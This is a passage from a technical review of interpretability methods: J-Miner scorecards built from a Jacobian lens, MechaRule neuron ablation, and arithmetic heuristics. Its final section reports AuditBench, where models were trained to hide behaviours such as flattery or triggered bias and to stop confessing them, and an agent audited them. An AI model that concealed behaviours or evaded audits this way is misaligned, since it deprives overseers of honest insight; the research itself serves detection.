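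A feature that strongly predicts annotators' preferences can still suggest the wrong reason for them. In one data set, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The rule "dislikes answers that bring up irrelevant topics" would fit these cases about as well as "dislikes sustainability", but the two rules would make very different predictions for questions about the environment.

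To test the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena preferences, then retrained it after reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest. The original model picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. The retrained model scored 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other tests. The feature had described a preference of the human annotators, which the original model had learned from their choices.

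## Rules built from a classifier's internal states

Most of the rules described so far use predicates that a researcher or a language model proposed after reading the inputs. *J-Miner*, a method by Yunfan Gao and colleagues, instead takes candidate predicates from the classifier's activations, then fits a short, explicit rule to them.

Gao and colleagues tested it on classifiers, which here are language models trained further to answer with a single label. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, separately on six yes-or-no tasks: detecting spam in text messages, positive sentiment in tweets, formal writing, positive film reviews, toxic comments and sarcastic headlines.

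### Translating activations into words

A language model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token of its input, and every layer updates these vectors. After the last layer, a matrix W_U converts a vector into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The logit lens applies W_U to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This works for layers near the end of the model, but the results are often unreadable for earlier layers because they encode information differently.

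The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), corrects for the difference. The researchers, at Anthropic, measured how a small change to a vector h at layer ℓ alters the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records these effects. Averaging it over many positions and about a thousand passages gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the word scores are

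W_U norm(J_ℓ h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The top words are those that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later, on average across contexts.

These words can correspond to something the model uses. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equally large "Rugby" component, and the model answered "Rugby".

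The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, and some of its top words make no sense. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes it as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and report others that are not there. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large models and left open how well their findings apply to small ones. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, the simpler logit lens predicted the model's next word better than the J-lens at almost every layer of two small GPT-2 models.

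### From words to a rule

J-Miner applies the lens to every token of a text in the later layers of the classifier and keeps the top three words each time. It discards words that name the task or its labels, such as "toxic" or "positive", and pools the rest into one set per text. Each word then becomes a yes-or-no variable, active if it is in that set, even if the text itself doesn't contain it.

This produces hundreds or thousands of candidates per task. J-Miner drops any word that is active in fewer than 3% of the texts used to build the rule and ranks the others by

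Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|,

where π₁(v) is the share of texts labelled 1 by the classifier in which word v is active, and π₀(v) is the share for label 0. Suppose "worse" is active in 40% of the tweets that the classifier labels negative and 10% of those it labels positive. Then Δ is 0.3. The best rule using only "worse" would match the classifier on ½ + Δ/2, or 65%, of a set with equal numbers of each label.

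The top 16 words go into a scorecard,

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆,

where cⱼ is 1 if word j is active and 0 otherwise. The rule predicts label 1 if z is above zero. Logistic regression chooses the weights and the starting score b to reproduce the classifier's predictions, not the correct labels. As an alternative, J-Miner searches for a Boolean rule that joins up to five of the 16 variables with "and", "or" and "not".

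One of the tweets reads "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens returns "amazing" at the token "soooo", which adds points for positive sentiment. "Bad" and "worse" are also active, although "worse" does not appear in the tweet. Together they subtract more than "amazing" adds. The total is −2.255, so the scorecard predicts "negative", as does the classifier. The Boolean rule gives the same answer because it predicts "positive" only when "bad" and "worse" are inactive.

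### Fidelity and the number of variables

Gao and colleagues compared these scorecards with ones they built the same way from words in the text. The table shows fidelity on held-out texts and the classifier's own accuracy.

| Task | Constant guess | 16 words from the text | 1 internal variable | 16 internal variables | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
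| Tweet sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 88.8% |
| Average | 53.6% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 92.0% |

On average, one internal variable predicted the classifier better than 16 words did, though not for sarcasm. The Boolean rules had at most five conditions and averaged 86.0%.

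Gao and colleagues also define compactness, the smallest number of variables a rule of a given type needs to reach a chosen fidelity. Finding this number is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for every case, but a computer can try every combination of one or two variables. Rare words that J-Miner has dropped could not change the result much, because adding a word can change predictions only for texts in which it is active. A word active in under 3% of texts can therefore raise fidelity by less than 3 percentage points.

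To reach 90% fidelity on the texts used to build them, rules needed a minimum of one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The other tasks needed at least three. The best pair for toxicity matched the classifier on 90.5% of those texts but only 86.3% of new ones. The minimums also depend on the target. The best pair for formality reached 89.8%, so a target of 89% would have lowered its minimum from three to two.

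The number of variables also doesn't show how much each one covers. A word from the text covers one spelling, while the internal variable "hate" can become active at "dark", "shameless" or many other words. Only 9.8% of activations coincided with the word's presence in the text. When Gao and colleagues ignored those cases and refitted the scorecards, fidelity hardly changed, at 88.6%. A scorecard with 16 internal variables is short, but computing them requires most of a neural network.

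Some of the variables may record a label the classifier has already computed rather than evidence for it. Gao and colleagues partly ruled this out by building rules from layer 14 alone. At that layer, the lens could barely recover the final label at the classifier's answer position, with 55–60% agreement for tweets, film reviews and toxicity. Rules built from the lens's output at the text's own tokens still reached 83–89%.

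Leaving out tokens without letters or digits reduced fidelity from 90.5% to 84.7% for toxicity and from 84.3% to 80.5% for tweets. A full stop is not itself toxic, so any useful information in its internal state must summarise the text before it.

### Deleting the words behind a variable

A variable can predict the classifier's output without affecting it. To test whether the variables in the rules did affect it, Gao and colleagues picked the active variable that contributed most to each score. They deleted the words where the lens had detected that variable and checked whether the classifier's output moved in the direction the rule predicted. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words from the same text.

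In one toxic comment, the lens found "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed both the classifier's verdict and the rule's verdict to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" changed neither verdict.

This case was unusually clear. Across the six tasks, the targeted deletions moved the output in the predicted direction 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 48.5% for random deletions. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for sarcasm to 21.5 for toxicity and was statistically significant for every task. Still, the predictions were wrong almost 40% of the time, even though they concerned only the direction of the change and the rule's most important variable.

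Random deletion was also an easy control to beat. It often removes words such as "the", while the lens tends to pick out emotive words, and deleting almost any insult should make a comment look less toxic. Deleting other emotive words from the same text would be a harder control. Even that would show only that the targeted words matter, because deleting them changes many activations at once and so cannot isolate the effect of the variable "hate". Ablating the internal state directly, as MechaRule does with neurons, would come closer to isolating it.

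### Does the rule describe the classifier or the task?

A rule can match an accurate classifier's outputs just by being good at the same task. The classifiers were right 92.0% of the time on average, so a list of the correct labels, which contains no information about the classifiers, would match their outputs equally often. The 16-variable rules matched them only 88.8% of the time. Toxicity is the only task where the rule matched clearly more often than the correct labels would have, at 90.5% compared with 85.5%.

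Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping the same 16 variables but refitting the weights to the correct labels. Average fidelity was 88.7%, almost the same as before. The original scorecards' weights therefore show little about how these classifiers combine evidence, since weights fitted to the correct labels work about as well.

The classifiers' errors are more informative, as wrong answers were in the ARC puzzles. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) also treated errors as the best evidence of whether people and image classifiers use the same strategy.

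The six classifiers made 281 errors on 3,300 held-out texts. J-Miner's rules gave the same wrong answer for 66.2% of these errors, and rules based on words in the text did so for 50.9%. This gap understates the difference between the two methods, because the word rules were wrong much more often overall. Readers can use the published figures to calculate how often each kind of rule matched the classifiers when the classifiers were right.

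| Rule | Matches when the classifier is right | Matches when the classifier is wrong | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 internal variables, fitted to the classifier | 90.0% | 66.2% | 0.42 |
| Same variables, fitted to correct labels | 90.1% | 63.7% | 0.41 |
| 16 words from the text | 71.6% | 50.9% | 0.10 |

The last column adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance, using

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

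The classifiers were right on 91.5% of the texts and J-Miner's rules on 85.2%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.915 × 0.852 + 0.085 × 0.148, or 79.2%, of the texts. They actually agreed on 88.0%, which gives a κ of 0.42. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains, κ cannot be high when two accuracies differ a lot. The word rules were right on only 69.7% of the texts, so their κ with the classifiers could not have exceeded about 0.35.

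J-Miner's rules were wrong on 10% of the texts that the classifiers got right, but on 66% of the texts that the classifiers got wrong. The rules therefore capture something about when the classifiers fail. Refitting the weights to the correct labels barely reduced this overlap in errors, so the information must come mostly from the variables, which are readings of the classifier's own activations. If the classifier misclassifies a sarcastic tweet as cheerful, the variable "happy" will probably be active, and any sensible weights will then give the wrong answer.

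Shared errors can have other causes. Some texts would mislead almost any reader, and some of the labels may be wrong, in which case a good rule should agree with the classifier. Testing a rule on several classifiers trained for the same task would help tell these causes apart. If a rule built from Qwen's activations predicted Qwen's errors much better than those of a Llama classifier, it would describe something specific to Qwen.

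### A text reader with higher fidelity

Using a J-Miner rule normally requires running the classifier to find out which variables are active. Gao and colleagues removed this requirement by training a separate text reader, a network with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text. They then fed the reader's predictions into the unchanged scorecard. In a second version, they also trained the reader to predict the classifier's verdict, but the final answer still came from the scorecard. The table gives averages over the six tasks. F1 combines precision and recall, and a reader that predicted every variable correctly would score 1.

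| Source of the answer | Fidelity to the classifier | F1 for the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with the classifier's actual variables | 88.8% | – |
| Scorecard with a reader trained on the variables | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Scorecard with a reader trained on variables and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 |
| Same reader network trained on verdicts, with no scorecard | 92.8% | – |

The scorecard matched the classifier more often when its inputs were wrong. The reader with 93.3% fidelity got all 16 variables right for only 17% of texts and averaged about four wrong per text. On sarcasm, its F1 was 0.363, but fidelity rose from 75.0% to 89.3%.

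The reader's mistakes helped because, when they changed the score, they moved it towards the classifier's verdict 91% of the time. In the *Twilight* example, the reader that was trained only on the variables omitted "amazing" and added seven negative words that were not active in the classifier, which lowered the score from −2.255 to −8.782. A likely explanation is that a tweet's overall tone is easier to learn than the particular words the lens will return, so the reader tends to switch on a whole group of negative variables when a tweet sounds negative.

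Researchers have seen this before in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts and then base their answer only on those concepts. The predicted concepts can carry extra information about the answer, a problem called leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts would allow. If we apply the same definition to fidelity, leakage could account for at most 4.5 points of the reader's average score, because the best possible rule for the actual variables must reach at least 88.8%.

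*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that leakage can occur when concepts are probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. J-Miner rounds every prediction to yes or no, but the choice of which variables to switch on can still convey the verdict.

The 93.3% is therefore a good result for a small copy of the classifier that needs little compute. It is not evidence that the scorecard describes the classifier's reasoning, because the same network did about as well without any scorecard. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open models can stand in for closed ones, likewise found that two models with matching predictions do not necessarily rely on the same parts of the input.

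### What the variable names mean

Unlike the other behavioural rules so far, J-Miner's original rules state conditions on the model's activations, so a person cannot check them by reading a text and needs white-box access. For example, "worse" is active when the lens ranks that word among its top three somewhere in the later layers. The condition "not worse" means only that the word never reached the top three there, not that the writer thinks something has improved or stayed the same.

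High fidelity does not show that the variables' names are meaningful either. When Gao and colleagues replaced the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on four tasks, average fidelity rose slightly, from 89.9% to 90.8%. But only 24 of the 64 selected variables were complete English words, compared with 63 for the Jacobian lens. The others included fragments such as "pekt" and "lessly". Features from a sparse autoencoder, which have no names until someone interprets them, reached 91.7% fidelity. All three methods extract enough information from the classifier's activations for a short rule, and the Jacobian lens mainly makes the rule easier to read.

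A readable list of active words can also suggest more about the mechanism than the evidence supports. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens can show what a model is representing but reveals little about how the model computed it. The scorecard describes how the variables combine, but that description comes from logistic regression, and Gao and colleagues did not check whether the classifier adds up evidence in the same way.

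The method worked on classifiers built from five other models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. Fidelity ranged from 77% to 94% across four tasks and was always higher than for word rules. The method did much worse on HateXplain, a hate-speech task with three labels, where rules using 16 internal variables reached 66.0% and rules using 16 words reached 65.3%.

Building such rules for chat models would be even harder. Each of these classifiers answers one question with one label, so a single set of 16 variables can cover all its behaviour. A chat model may refuse a request because of its topic, wording or stated purpose, and the relevant variables could differ between kinds of request.

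## Rules tied to individual neurons

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* presents MechaRule, which ablates individual neurons, whereas J-Miner's test deleted words from a text. MechaRule learns a behavioural rule, uses it to choose which part of the model to search, and checks whether ablating neurons there changes the behaviour.

In the main example, Sovrano and colleagues gave three models arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations and whole numbers up to 299. Qwen2-7B answered 71.8% correctly, Qwen2-1.5B 55.2%, and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, 2.0%. The researchers also studied a safety-related behaviour, and some of the totals below cover both tasks.

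### From a behavioural rule to a neuron

Each layer of these models contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes the vector for one token at a time and adds its output to that vector. A "neuron" in MechaRule is one number in that output. The method has four stages:

1. A language model compares prompts that the model under study got right and wrong, and proposes predicates such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". RuleSHAP turns these into rules that predict correct answers.
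2. MechaRule picks a varied sample of prompts that match a rule and prompts that don't. A fast approximation estimates each neuron's influence and provides a list of candidates.
3. MechaRule ablates candidate neurons by setting them to their average value while the model writes its answer, and records which answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
4. For each neuron that changes enough answers, RuleSHAP runs again. This time it looks for a rule that predicts which prompts the ablation affects.

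The third stage relies on flip rates. Take a set S of prompts that the model originally answers correctly. The flip rate of neuron j on S is

δ_S(j) = (prompts in S answered wrongly when j is ablated) / (all prompts in S).

For prompts that the model originally got wrong, the flip rate counts corrected answers instead. If δ₊ is the flip rate on prompts that match the rule and δ₋ the rate on the others, then

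strength = max(δ₊, δ₋) and selectivity = δ₊ − δ₋.

Suppose the rule is "the result is between 150 and 180", and ablating a neuron spoils 32 of 64 matching answers and 8 of 64 others. The flip rates are 0.5 and 0.125, so the neuron has a strength of 0.5 and a selectivity of 0.375. A neuron that spoiled half the answers in each set would be equally strong but have a selectivity of zero.

### Testing neurons in groups

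Qwen2-1.5B had 43,008 candidate neurons. Ablating each one separately on 128 prompts would require generating about 5.5 million answers for a single rule. MechaRule saves work by ablating many neurons together and discarding the whole group if few answers change.

Suppose only one of 16 neurons matters. Ablating all 16 changes many answers, so the search splits them into two groups of eight, ablates each group separately, and discards the one with no effect. It repeats this with the remaining group until one neuron is left. That takes 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 tests, compared with 16 if each neuron is tested individually. With 1,024 neurons, it takes 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 tests instead of 1,024. If k neurons out of N matter, the number of tests grows roughly as k log(N/k) + k.

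A real example comes from an early layer of Qwen2-7B. All the prompts were ones that the model had answered correctly.

| Neurons ablated together | Answers spoiled where the rule applies | Answers spoiled elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 475 | 99% | 100% |
| 237 of them | 16% | 19% |
| The other 238 | 100% | 99% |
| One of those 238 | 97% | 100% |

A single neuron accounted for almost the whole effect. The search also kept a neuron from the weaker half that spoiled only 2% of answers where the rule applied and 11% elsewhere. MechaRule keeps some fairly weak neurons because it applies its nominal strength threshold of 0.2 to the upper end of a confidence interval, to avoid discarding strong neurons when samples are small.

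Group testing works only if the effect of ablating a neuron remains visible when MechaRule also ablates its neighbours. This is likely when the effect is harmful, since ablating more neurons usually does more harm. It is less likely when ablating the neuron corrects an error, because ablating hundreds of others with it may make the answer wrong again.

Sovrano and colleagues also ablated each candidate neuron separately to check for missed neurons, using one rule for each comparison. The table combines the three models' results for arithmetic.

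| Neuron's strength | Found, among neurons whose ablation spoils answers | Found, among neurons whose ablation corrects answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 89 of 89 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 134 of 143 | 6 of 54 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 233 of 364 | 10 of 141 |

Across both tasks, MechaRule found 97.0% of the strongest neurons (129 of 133) with 2.14% as many ablations as exhaustive testing. It found 66.0% of all neurons with a strength of at least 0.2.

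### What the ablations removed

MechaRule located 1,749 neurons in total. Ablating them removed 97.6% to 100% of the target behaviour, depending on the model and task, and 100% for arithmetic in all three models.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers ablated the neurons one at a time and counted an answer as removed if ablating any one of them changed it. By that count, forty neurons that each changed an independent 20% of answers would together remove 99.99%. In Qwen2-7B, ablating only the neuron in the first table removes nearly 100% of correct answers. GPT-J solved only 2% of the prompts, so its 100% figure applies only to those.

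For 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's wrong answers, ablating at least one of 135 neurons produced the right answer. Different errors may need different ablations, so this result does not provide a way to repair the model.

Only 399 of the 1,749 neurons (23%) had a rule with an MCC of 0.70 or more on held-out prompts. That standard is moderate, because the refusal rule used earlier to illustrate MCC scored 0.69 even though a quarter of the refusals it predicted were wrong. For arithmetic, 241 of 485 neurons (50%) reached 0.70.

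Even the arithmetic result is uncertain. For Qwen2-7B, 114 of 135 neurons had rules that passed on held-out prompts, but only 41 did when the researchers selected and scored rules on all the prompts. Scoring a rule on the data used to select it should normally raise its score. MCC depends on the mix of prompts, and the held-out mix may have been easier.

### What a neuron's rule means

A rule from the fourth stage predicts when ablating a neuron changes the model's answer, but this does not establish that the model follows the rule.

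Suppose ablating a neuron mostly spoils answers above 200, and the rule "the result is above 200" predicts well which answers are spoiled. The neuron may respond to large results and help the model produce them. But the model may instead be less certain about large results, so that almost any disturbance spoils them. The rule would then describe where the model is fragile, and ablating an unrelated neuron could lead to the same rule. Even if the neuron responds to large results, the rule does not explain how the model gets from 226 and 68 to 158. Sovrano and colleagues claim only to have evidence that the neurons are necessary under ablation. They do not claim evidence that the neurons are sufficient or that the rule is the only possible description.

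Ablation can also cause general damage. The early-layer neuron in Qwen2-7B has a strength of 1.00 but a selectivity of −0.03, so it matters just as much when the rule doesn't apply. It may carry something the model needs for any output. MechaRule records selectivity but does not discard unselective neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking a small set of neurons together could suddenly destroy a model's general language abilities, although masking them one at a time did little. Those neurons were mostly in the outer layers, in the MLPs' output weights. Of the 50 strongest neurons MechaRule found for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 42 were in two early layers.

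In Qwen2-7B, the lists for the two tasks contained 135 and 120 neurons, and only nine neurons appeared in both. This suggests that most of the located neurons are more specific, since a neuron that damaged everything should usually appear in both lists. However, the nine shared neurons could include some of the strongest.

Several controls would help rule out general damage. Researchers could ablate random neurons from the same layer, disturbing the activations by the same amount, and check whether the same answers change. They could also test whether the model still writes ordinary text and solves unrelated problems. Comparing prompts on which the model was equally confident would separate a specific effect from the tendency of less confident answers to change easily. A wrong answer such as "159" also suggests a more specific fault than a string of nonsense does.

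Many of the rules also depend on which value replaces a neuron's activation during ablation. When the researchers replaced each activation with the observed value closest to that neuron's average, the number of neurons with any rule in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50.

Other methods test sufficiency instead of necessity. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that preserve a model's output when the prompt changes. On a sentiment task, fixing an average of 1.5 neurons in Gemma 2 2B preserved the output for 92% of altered prompts, compared with 46% for the three neurons that an attribution method ranked highest. But the researchers set these neurons to 6.5 times their highest recorded activation, so the result shows that the neurons can force an output, not that they normally determine it.

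### Whether an accurate rule helps the search

A good rule can reveal a neuron that would otherwise look unimportant. Suppose a rule applies to 10% of prompts, and ablating a neuron spoils 40% of the answers to those prompts but 2% of the others. Ablating it then spoils only 5.8% of answers overall. The neuron has a strength of 0.4 when the prompts are divided by the rule, but would fall well below the threshold of 0.2 if they were divided at random.

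Sovrano and colleagues compared four ways of dividing and sampling prompts. In the last one, they shuffled the labels before learning a rule, so the rule could not describe the model's behaviour.

| How MechaRule chose the prompts | Located neurons with a rule | Rules with MCC of at least 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule, varied sample | 1,486 | 399 |
| No rule, prompts grouped by internal similarity | 1,211 | 342 |
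| Learned rule, random sample | 1,170 | 258 |
| Rule from shuffled labels, varied sample | 242 | 124 |

Faithful rules clearly guided the search better than unfaithful ones. Their advantage over no rule was much smaller, and choosing a varied sample made more difference than having a rule. Accurate rules helped mainly by locating more neurons. Of the neurons found with learned rules, 27% had a rule that passed, compared with 51% of those found with shuffled labels.

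### Arithmetic from many small rules

MechaRule draws on earlier evidence that language models do arithmetic with many crude rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In Llama, they found a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

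A few such neurons can narrow down an answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 has all three properties, so the neurons together identify the answer without any one of them doing the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

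The researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama's arithmetic. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted one of their categories, such as a range of results or a remainder. They created the categories by looking at the neurons, and for a match they required only about 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those its category predicted.

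Their ablations had better controls for general damage than MechaRule's. They switched off all the neurons in one category and compared prompts that fitted the category with prompts that didn't. Accuracy usually fell more on the matching prompts, where it dropped by an average of 29 points from about 95%. In another test, they ablated the neurons whose categories fitted a particular prompt, and accuracy fell much more than when they ablated the same number of arithmetic neurons from other categories.

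This account is somewhat at odds with MechaRule's strongest neurons. If each heuristic contributes only a little, ablating one should rarely change an answer, and a search for neurons that each change many answers when ablated will miss most heuristics. The two studies also define "neuron" differently. Nikankin and colleagues studied units inside the MLP, while each MechaRule neuron sums the contributions of all the units in a layer's MLP. A single MechaRule neuron could therefore carry many heuristics, or something unrelated to arithmetic.

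Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were shared. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

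The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could usually read the answer from the model's state by layer 19, so they may have copied the answer itself instead of repairing the calculation. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, so a rule that describes a neuron's behaviour in equations may need changing for word problems.

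Other researchers describe the same arithmetic in terms of periodic functions, or waves. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises work in which models use slow waves to represent a number's approximate size and fast ones for remainders. In another account, models place numbers on a helix, and in a third, they use separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. These accounts can overlap with the heuristics, because a neuron that activates most for numbers ending in 8 could be responding to a wave that repeats every ten numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition can use different strategies, and that their representations depend partly on chance.

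### Reading rules from a model's weights

MechaRule starts with behaviour and then examines the model's internals, whereas *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts with the weights of GPT-2 small's attention heads. For each pair of input features, the weights show how strongly one word attends to an earlier word and whether this raises or lowers the activity of an output feature. A high score for "then" attending to "If" gives the rule "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier".

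Some rules require a word to be absent. One feature is active at "com" after "://" in a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses the feature by drawing attention away. A person shown only examples that activate the feature would probably miss this exception. The weights point to the missing condition, which anyone can then test on new text. When Friedman and colleagues inserted such distracting words, the features' average activity fell.

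Most features needed about 100 rules for a good description, more than the examples suggest, and the descriptions were worse in later layers. The rules also predict when an internal feature is active rather than what GPT-2 will write.

The Python programs for attention heads described earlier raise a similar problem with controls. Hayes and colleagues compared the effects of replacing heads with programs and of deleting the heads. In TinyLlama, deletion raised perplexity no more than replacement did until about a quarter of the heads were deleted, while in GPT-2 and Llama, replacement raised it less throughout. Question-answering scores were nearly the same under both methods until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. Good test scores after replacement are therefore weak evidence that the programs captured what those heads do.

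Researchers can sometimes recover the whole program from a very small network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read an input step by step and carry a hidden state forward. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output digit and a carry digit. The method turns the transitions between such clusters into a table and searches for formulas that reproduce it. The new carry is 1 if at least two of three digits (the two input digits and the old carry) are 1, which is an m-of-n test like those in TREPAN's trees.

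The method produced perfect Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. The evidence for mechanistic faithfulness is much stronger for these programs than for a surrogate fitted to outputs, because their variables come from the network's states. But the researchers used the smallest networks they could find that solved each task perfectly, so the states were unusually easy to interpret.

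In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did something similar for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They rewrote each network as an equivalent program that was far too long to read, then removed parts that made little difference to its outputs. They accepted a shortened program only if it matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

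The method often produced short programs for networks that also worked on inputs longer than those in their training data. One program counted symbols to find the most common, and another kept track of open brackets. The method failed on networks that did not generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks use more entangled mechanisms. If so, a search for a short rule faithful to the network's mechanism would fail because no such rule exists.

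## Finding hidden behaviours with and without access to internals

J-Miner and MechaRule explain a behaviour that someone has already chosen, such as labelling tweets or doing subtraction. People who audit a new model often don't know which behaviour to look for, so they need tools that lead them to the right rule.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's internals helps in finding hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models to conceal a behaviour and had an AI agent look for it. In some runs the agent used tools that read or changed the model's activations, and in others it used only the model's inputs and outputs.

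### Models that conceal a behaviour

The researchers chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback if the user is an Anthropic researcher, have a trigger. These triggers are in the network's weights, unlike those that Sovrano planted by instruction.

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Half learned their behaviour from transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned theirs from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

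Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. To make the training data, the researchers told a Claude model to play PRISM-4 with the same behaviour, pressed it for confessions and had another model rewrite its answers without the admissions. They trained half of the 56 models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the rest with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and this made confessions rarer.

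### What the agent could use

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit and set that model's system instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had an extra tool.

Four of these tools were black-box. Prefilling let the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling made the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gave the model raw text to continue, outside any conversation. The fourth tool supplied 50 test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. The first three also had "scaffolded" versions, in which another language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results.

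Five tools were white-box. Three read activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other two added a steering vector to the activations while the model answered. One vector was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to imitate the effect of prefilling a confession.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted up to ten guesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared them with the true description, and the attempt succeeded if any guess captured the core of the behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts for each model and tool.

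A correct guess is a behavioural rule in words, and the agent was instructed to state both the trigger and the change in behaviour. The scorer checked guesses against the researchers' description, not against new outputs. Success therefore measures whether the agent recovered the planted rule, much like Sovrano's exact matches, rather than the guess's fidelity to the model's behaviour. If training had taught a model a slightly different rule, an accurate guess about its behaviour could be marked wrong.

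The scoring is generous in another way, because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. Flattery and deferring to users are also common faults in language models, so an agent might sometimes name them without querying the model.

### Success by tool and training method

| Tool | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
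| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded tools did best, although they gave the agent no new kind of access. Text completion was no better than chat until another model wrote the inputs.

The success of scaffolded text completion also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that learned concealment by imitation, and 82.6% on those that learned it by KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4's flaw may produce another such document when asked to continue a text. The tool would then be recovering a description from the training data, and no such description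 would exist for a behaviour that arose in some other way.

The table below compares the white-box tools with chat alone in each group.

| Source of the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average success, all tools | Effect of white-box tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 51.3% | +6.7 |
| Documents | KTO | – | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | Imitation | – | less than 1 either way |
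| Transcripts | KTO | 22.2% | −3.8 |

In the first group, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Across all four groups, gains and losses nearly cancel out, and the average is about 35%, the same as for chat alone. Honesty steering accounts for much of this low average. The other four white-box tools average between 38% and 39%, slightly better than chat but far below the scaffolded tools.

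On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the first group would have greatly overestimated most tools.

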